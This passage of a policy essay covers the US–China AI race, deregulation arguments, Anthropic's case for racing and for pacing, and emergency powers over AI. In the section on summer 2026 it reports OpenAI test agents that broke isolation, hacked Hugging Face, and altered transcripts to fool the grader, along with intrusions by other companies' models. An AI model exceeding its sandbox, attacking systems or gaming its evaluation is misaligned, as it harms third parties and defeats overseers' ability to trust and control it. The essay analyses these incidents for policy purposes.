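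There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to their opponent's last move, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A laboratory game can't reproduce the fear of extinction or the caution of a large organisation. But the leader in Armstrong's model is safe only because the second team calculates that overtaking isn't worth the risk and gives up. If the second team is more reckless when it is losing, the leader will have to take more risk than the formula implies, or let the second team win.

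## Loosening AI regulation to stay ahead of China

In the models, each racer decides how much safety to give up for speed. Governments face a similar choice when they write rules for AI companies, and the American government has mostly chosen speed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, whose requirements he called "onerous". He issued his own order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and commissioned an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind such steps the "Regulation Sacrifice". He describes it as the view that every month gained is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight, so a country should win first and write its safety rules afterwards.

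### Prosperity and security

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a bill through the House with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters warned was needed to keep America from losing the race to China. The moratorium never became law. AI companies had already asked for federal law to override state law (pre-emption). Google wanted this for state laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and OpenAI told the government that a patchwork of state rules could undermine America's lead.

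David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. He wrote on X that the old executive order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and said that China "obviously" would not.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that AI, which he calls superintelligence or SI, was bringing extraordinary prosperity. He then opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026), though he also said the technology had some bad elements and people had to be careful. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance had said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and had warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to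 strengthen their armies and surveillance.

Under the promise of prosperity, people accept some risk in return for wealth, as in Jones's model. That may be a good trade, but it doesn't imply that the danger will ever end. Only the promise of security can lead to a safe state. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the fear behind the promise of security, which is that American economic and military dominance will disappear if China gains a decisive advantage, and some people think Western liberal democracy could disappear too.

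Even the promise of security is incomplete, because a policy of sustaining dominance has no end point. Aschenbrenner at least tried to explain how the winner would use its lead to make AI safe everywhere. The ten-year moratorium also fits badly with a plan to regulate after winning. It would have run from 2025 to 2035, and Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. On a timetable like his, the states would have regained their powers long after the most dangerous years.

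### How long a lead lasts

Abiri thinks the argument makes three wrong assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers significantly, and that deregulation makes the country safer on balance.

His evidence on the first comes mostly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test from 24.3 to 1.6. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

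Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads. The cost of running models fell 280-fold in about two years. DeepSeek spent around $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, while American competitors were spending roughly $100 million. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Almost two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open source, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

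The convergence was real, but the scores on the two tests may overstate it. In conversation, the gap nearly closed. Arena ratings, like chess ratings, matter only relative to one another. If they were around 1,300, a 9.3% lead would be about 120 points, enough to win two votes in three, and a 1.7% lead would be about 22 points, enough to win 53%. The two tests, however, have a maximum score, so gaps on them shrink as both sides approach it, even if one model is pulling ahead at harder work. The figures also stop in early 2025. In September 2026 Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while Chinese researchers in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) thought they were behind by months or more.

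The case for deregulation could rest on a short lead. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the leader's advantage might grow, and one year might be long enough to use it. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. His evidence is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stay dominant indefinitely, but less of one for Aschenbrenner, who wants to use a short lead quickly.

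Much of the same evidence supports more regulation of a particular kind. If rivals catch up by stealing models or learning from leaked research, a government that wants to keep its lead should make laboratories improve their security. It should also be careful about selling rivals chips. In December 2025 Trump approved exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to China, which Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called "nuts". Selling China better chips is inconsistent with lifting safety rules on the ground that China is close behind and every month matters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the sale partly by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, which later models have not borne out. Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026.

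### How much regulation slows developers

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can save time. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", and firms that used it reached the market 40% sooner than those going through the standard process. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental regulation tended to encourage innovation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration, and much less to its digital regulation.

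Most of this evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation, though the dispute is often about whether to regulate at all. A ten-month drug review is better than a 27-month one, but a company that needed no approval could start selling at once. Firms that completed testing in the sandbox later received 6.6 times as much investment as others, but they may have been stronger firms to begin with. Abiri presents one survey as early evidence about AI regulation, although its questions to investors were about digital assets. None of these studies measures how long a safety rule would delay a frontier model.

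Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot, for roughly six months while they assessed its security. Once they had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. A new rule can therefore cause a substantial delay at first and a much shorter one later. That is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but it doesn't help a developer who expects the race to end soon.

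Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain mortgages and credit lines. Badly designed AI rules could likewise drive out small developers and leave the field to a few large companies. The best argument for pre-emption is that fifty different sets of state rules might have a similar effect, but that argument supports replacing them with one federal rule. Google's proposal included a unified national framework, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state rules without enacting a federal safety law to replace them.

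Abiri's first two arguments are also in tension. If American leads last only months, a rule that delays American developers by six months could use up the whole lead, as a six-month safety pause would in Aschenbrenner's example. Evidence that China is catching up therefore makes delay more damaging, unless the lead is already too short to be worth protecting.

How much a rule slows AI development also depends on what it delays. The Chinese assessment postponed a public release, and a company can train its next model while it waits, though with less income from the last one. A limit on training would directly slow the development of the most advanced models. The race is therefore a much better argument against limits on training than against safety tests before release.

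### Whether deregulation makes the country safer

Abiri's third assumption matters most, since a longer lead is useful only if it brings more security than deregulation takes away. Defenders of this assumption can draw on the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is far stronger, because the strong side can get its way without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to fight.

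Abiri replies by looking at three periods. He fears huge cyberattacks and floods of false information in the near term, then help with making biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. He argues that in each period deregulation removes protections such as labels showing where a video came from, screening of synthetic DNA orders, safety evaluations of models and legal liability for harm. Rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities, so the country would have given up its protections for a brief advantage.

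He is most convincing about rules that have little to do with speed. DNA screening burdens the companies that make DNA but would hardly slow an AI laboratory, so abolishing it would gain nothing in the race. Organski's argument is also about a great preponderance of power, and a few months' lead in AI may not amount to one.

Rules that do slow the leader are harder to judge. The case for lifting one depends on how much that would reduce the chance of China winning, as well as on how much America would lose if China won. In an invented example, lifting a testing requirement lowers the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 28%. If a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI, lifting the requirement is worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk of losing control. The true effect on China's chances might be larger, but someone who wants to abolish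 the rule has to estimate it.

Someone can also want to win the race without supporting deregulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place.

### Whether China holds back

Sacks's "obviously not" could have meant that China wouldn't regulate its AI companies, or that it wouldn't slow down its most advanced AI. The first claim was already false. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered. But these rules control AI's public output more than its capabilities, and Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules. Abiri sees this as a milder Chinese version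 of the Regulation Sacrifice.

Chinese officials discuss loss of control of AI. According to enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου*, which relays a Reuters report, the risk first appeared explicitly in a national AI safety framework in September 2024. That version said that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and the 2026 version mentions deception.

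In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, however, and it does not call for slowing down.

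Later that month Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, complained in the Party School's newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wants faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology. He also wants stronger central Party leadership over security and a national network that uses AI to detect threats in real time.

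The official position on development itself is much firmer. In a September 2026 essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen worries mainly that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that fears were no reason to restrict AI development. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* quotes him as wanting limits only on systems that could exceed their designed bounds or change their own goals. That exception covers the systems that people worried about losing control of AI fear most.

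Chinese companies are also pushing ahead. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Xi Jinping warned in October 2026 against a blind rush into new industries, but his warning was about wasted money. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) connects it with underused computing centres and local debt.

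So Sacks was wrong about regulation but probably right that China will not slow its frontier development on its own. It is less clear whether China would slow down together with America. In CFR's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down "complete BS". Official Chinese reactions so far give his view little support. When the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, *China Daily* described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But *China Daily* also complained that the plan excluded China, so China might respond differently to an American proposal that included it as an equal partner.

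Trump is unwilling to slow AI development because America is ahead, while Beijing wants to continue because China is behind. If both governments keep to this reasoning, no change in the size of the lead would persuade them to stop.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. These are the firmest results so far because both sides confirmed them, but the channel does not require anyone to prevent incidents. Trump said the same day that America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

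The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech against regulation. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

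The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's version and that of the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese record also includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, but it is short and adds little detail. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Both sides' accounts therefore support the promise of cooperation, but the military principle comes mainly from Bessent's account, and so far only Trump has used the phrase "joint guardrails".

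Trump's speech and his announcement a day later are compatible if the guardrails apply only to armed forces. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, though neither country could easily check whether a person or a machine had made the other's decisions. It would not change what an AI company has to do before releasing a model. A joint rule on testing frontier models would address the case for deregulation more directly, because American companies would no longer fear that testing put them behind competitors who skipped it.

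## Anthropic's case for joining the race, and for slowing it

AI companies fear falling behind as much as governments do. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is unusual because its founders set out to build a technology they thought might be catastrophic. Since September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that the whole industry should slow down. Both positions depend on the belief that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does.

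### Why a careful company joined

Amodei explains the decision to found Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He entered the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medicine, and by 2016 he was working on its risks and wondering whether to stay in the field. He came to believe that the danger depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Since many developers can build powerful AI, he thinks it matters a great deal that some do it well. Declining to build it, he adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

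A careful company is also supposed to make its competitors safer by publishing methods they can copy and attracting researchers they would like to hire. Amodei asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and he says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. At least as he describes it, this distinguishes his plan from Aschenbrenner's.

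A leading company has the most influence over the others, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's example cuts it by a quarter, to 15%. If the extra competition then raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20%, and Anthropic has not reduced it overall.

Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's evidence for the good one is mostly his own experience of hiring and his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The one better-documented example came in September, when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The evidence for the bad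 effect is also indirect, though in Armstrong's model an additional team usually makes a race more dangerous.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's example draws others into both the race to superintelligence and the race to the top. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent. A careful company could then stay slightly behind the leaders, giving up some influence to avoid setting the pace. Anthropic has not done this, though it would have been a natural reading of the founding case.

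The premise that AI is coming anyway also deserves some suspicion. In January 2026, thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticised Amodei for committing himself to racing on the ground that others would go ahead regardless. If five companies each predict that the other four will carry on, all five predictions come true, partly because each company acts on its prediction. The premise is probably more accurate now than when Anthropic began, since more companies can build advanced AI systems, but that is partly because of Anthropic.

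### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as the company's models reach set levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, a change the newsletter Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

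Anthropic's case for slowing the race follows from its founding case for joining it. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses its influence and they set the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by a single laboratory would change who was in front but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing.

But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company would lose a lot by pausing, because that is when it will be tempted to continue. The new condition leaves Anthropic free to continue in those circumstances. The condition for a pause may also seldom be met. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The episode also counts against the Race to the Top, which was supposed to pull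 competitors up to Anthropic's standards, because Anthropic changed its own standard in response to competitors' behaviour.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His other reason was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

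In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, they communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, broke into Hugging Face together, and then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that the attack seemed aimed more at working out how the scoring worked than at stealing the answers.

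The attack did little damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this. The attack is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents during a routine test, but any estimate of how much worse the next one might be is guesswork.

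Amodei also warns against treating OpenAI's incident as one company's failure, and incidents at other companies support his view. KTVU lists an intrusion by a Meta model and three by Google's Gemini. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Amodei describes the other companies' incidents as less severe than OpenAI's, but Anthropic, which joined the race on the grounds that it would be careful, had still made the same kind of mistake.

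People proposed slowing AI as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks slowing made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying alignment on the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

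The September plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so they would need government help.
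3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Training and research continue under this kind of pacing, but Amodei thinks the second step is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pass them. He therefore wants democracies to make the lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington in his essay to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad.

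Beijing's hostile reply is unsurprising, since Amodei wants to keep China behind in the second step and then secure its cooperation in the third. The Decoder had already found "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A defender could say that China will have more reason to negotiate if it cannot expect to overtake. But in Armstrong's model, doubling the lead adds no safety if it also doubles the enmity, and export controls plausibly increase both.

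### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release, and to publish serious incidents.
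- Government agencies, or outsiders licensed by them, would test and audit the models. Officials could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure.
- Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
- After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait.
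- Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Companies have long used AI for small parts of model development, such as filtering data, and he wants the limit set somewhere between that and full automation. He would also let states pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Both positions conflict with the White House's approach to regulation.

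Anthropic also acted on its own, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve alignment and guard the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Smaller internal research continues. Several dozen technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and Anthropic is moving more than a hundred others. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the teams they are leaving as dedicated to pushing the frontier. The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it may use a new model for safety and security research but not to improve its successor.

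How much time would all this gain? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

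These are medians with wide uncertainty. The lower row generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The upper row assumes developers keep to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, which is more than Anthropic has promised in its trial. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

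Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close. The delay may be a substantial commercial sacrifice even if Lifland is right about how much safety it gains. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would still produce about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

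Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the waiting period, but he doubts Amodei's hope that a slowdown in America alone can make the risk "very small". He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

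### How much time a lead buys

Amodei writes in his September essay that he wants an extra year or two, but he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This is a problem even without Lifland's pessimism. If dangerous capabilities are 12 months away at full speed, and China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, American companies could slow to about 63% of full speed and arrive level with China in 19 months. They would gain seven months by using up their whole lead.

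A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives some reason to think the true allowance is larger. It estimates that China is about 6–7 months behind now, and would be about 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The first figure relies mainly on the research group Epoch, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. The author would add about two months for this, making the gap closer to nine months.

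The second figure is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that China recovers about half of that lead, 6.5 months, through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining 6.5 months fit Epoch's measurement quite well. But there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and nobody has observed Chinese laboratories working without American models to learn from.

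ChinaTalk's analysis compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. Besides distilling, they can read about techniques that Americans have already shown to work, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price. If American companies slow down, the Chinese companies have less to copy. In the example above, if China had to rely on its own work, it might arrive 13 or 14 months after the original date instead of seven, and American companies could then work at about half speed. That delay is an upper limit, because China would keep what it had already learned.

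American companies could also give up a good deal of computing power without losing a proportionate part of their lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If 13 months of lead come from four doublings, each is worth a little over three months, which gives a rough idea of what a restriction would cost:

| American computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead from computing power | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
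|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

Halving the computing power would therefore remove between a quarter and a half of the lead. ChinaTalk's analyst concludes that such restrictions would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a longer estimate in November 2025, equating a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, compared with about eleven months on IFP's scale. The table also assumes that China's supply of chips grows no faster than America's, which depends on export controls that Washington has alternately loosened and tightened.

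Longer safety tests before release might not shrink the American lead over China at all. If distilling American models speeds China up by six months, and American companies hold each model back for six more months, China gets new models to distill about six months later. But longer tests wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and an unreleased model has already attacked Hugging Face.

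The argument also weakens if the companies succeed in stopping distillation by other means. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences reducing what distillers harvest by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but delaying a release would then do little to hold China back. It may well not last, because Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and developers who use Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks China has followed most successfully in programming and is now closest to the Americans there. Since AI research is mostly programming, an average lead of seven months may overstate the lead in the capability that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

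### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down. Several had told her that stricter export controls would make slowing down more comfortable, but nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, people can always object to slowing down by saying that America should get ahead first.

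Qian thinks much of the anxiety comes from evidence with little bearing on frontier AI. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people often cite those who have returned to China. People also cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person, and that extra power is of little use without advanced chips and memory. The second reply is much better, since the per-person figure seems irrelevant to a data centre. China's surveillance data would not help much either, because progress depends increasingly on specialised training data that Chinese laboratories still buy from others.

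Qian may underestimate how reasonable it is to want a margin for error. Estimates of rivals have been badly wrong before, as with the missile gap, and a government that fears permanent Chinese domination will want a lead of more than a few months. But Amodei doesn't say how large the margin should be, so nobody can tell whether the lead he wants to build is a temporary means to a slowdown or a permanent aim.

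Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear which capabilities the lead should be in, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when China is strong in manufacturing and energy. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those strengths. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for AI. That is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does not show that a lead of any particular size would make either country safe.

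### Who profits and who decides

Anthropic sells the product whose development Amodei wants to slow. It went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% eleven days later, when he announced the six-week delay. Investors were also reacting that day to his remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay was good for business. But it does make the delay harder to present as a great financial sacrifice.

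Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any of them when it becomes inconvenient. The change to the pledge on pausing is a good example of such a revision. The American Conservative adds that heavy regulation would burden newcomers more than rich incumbents and would amount to a cartel.

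Amodei partly answers this in his second essay. His rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. He also insists that companies keep their ordinary liability for harm, which a company expecting the law to protect it would be unlikely to do. He writes that self-regulation by large technology companies should not be trusted as a complete solution. But a newcomer would still face the full rules just as it caught up with Anthropic.

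Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have the force of government behind them. He says an evaluator who sits beside better-paid staff with the same skills will probably apply to join them, and he thinks the evaluators are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The American Conservative reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. According to thezvi, laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

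Amodei now supports a legal duty to admit evaluators. This would remove Anthropic's power to send them away, but it would not settle who chooses and pays them. METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which is some evidence that evaluators can report things relevant to safety. However, a company about to sell shares had no obvious reason to hide how fast it was improving.

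Karpf's question about who should set the pace applies equally to the decision to join the race. A catastrophe from a misaligned system would kill people who never used Claude and had no say in whether to build the system. Amodei's reply to the image of the dice, that developers can improve the odds, doesn't address their lack of a say. A company that stores explosives beside a town may cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%, but the townspeople can still object that nobody asked them whether to accept the remaining risk.

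A defender of Anthropic can answer that the explosives were coming to the town anyway. If joining the race cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, it saves 160 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, and the people nobody consulted benefit too. Requiring everyone's consent would then protect the more dangerous course. This is a serious argument, but it works only if joining lowers the risk. Anthropic makes that estimate itself and profits from concluding that it does. Every rival that considers itself the more careful developer can make the same argument, and Tan's model showed what happens when two players both believe it.

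Laws like those Amodei proposes would give government officials part of the decision, because they could stop a training run that the company's executives thought safe. American officials would still be deciding for the rest of the world. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it time to deliberate. But he has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he promises to stop only if Anthropic concludes that AI cannot be built safely. As thezvi notes, he does not explain how the company would find that out, or whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound every country. If he would not, the public could use the extra time only to discuss how companies should build powerful AI, since the decision to build it would already have been made.

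## Emergency powers over AI in the United States

Amodei wants Congress to let officials stop a dangerous training run. American presidents and governors already hold many emergency powers, which they may use only in a declared or claimed emergency and with fewer of the usual checks. Legislators wrote most of these powers for wars, embargoes and floods. People who would use them on AI argue that the danger is grave, that ordinary lawmaking is too slow, and that the powers will lapse once the danger has passed. That last claim can be checked against the long record of earlier emergency powers. But the US government did not declare an emergency when it forced a company to withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026.

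### Speeding AI up or holding it back

A president who fears that China will build superintelligence first could use emergency law to build data centres faster. The president could also try to use the same law to restrain AI companies if the technology itself seemed dangerous.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to direct private industry for national defence. Under Title I, the government can require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's, and under Title III it can pay for new production capacity. IFP (2025) proposed using both powers to speed up the construction of AI data centres. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The president can usually use the Act without declaring an emergency, but must show a connection with national defence. Congress has to renew the Act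 every few years, and it does not clearly allow the president to forbid a company to train or release a model.

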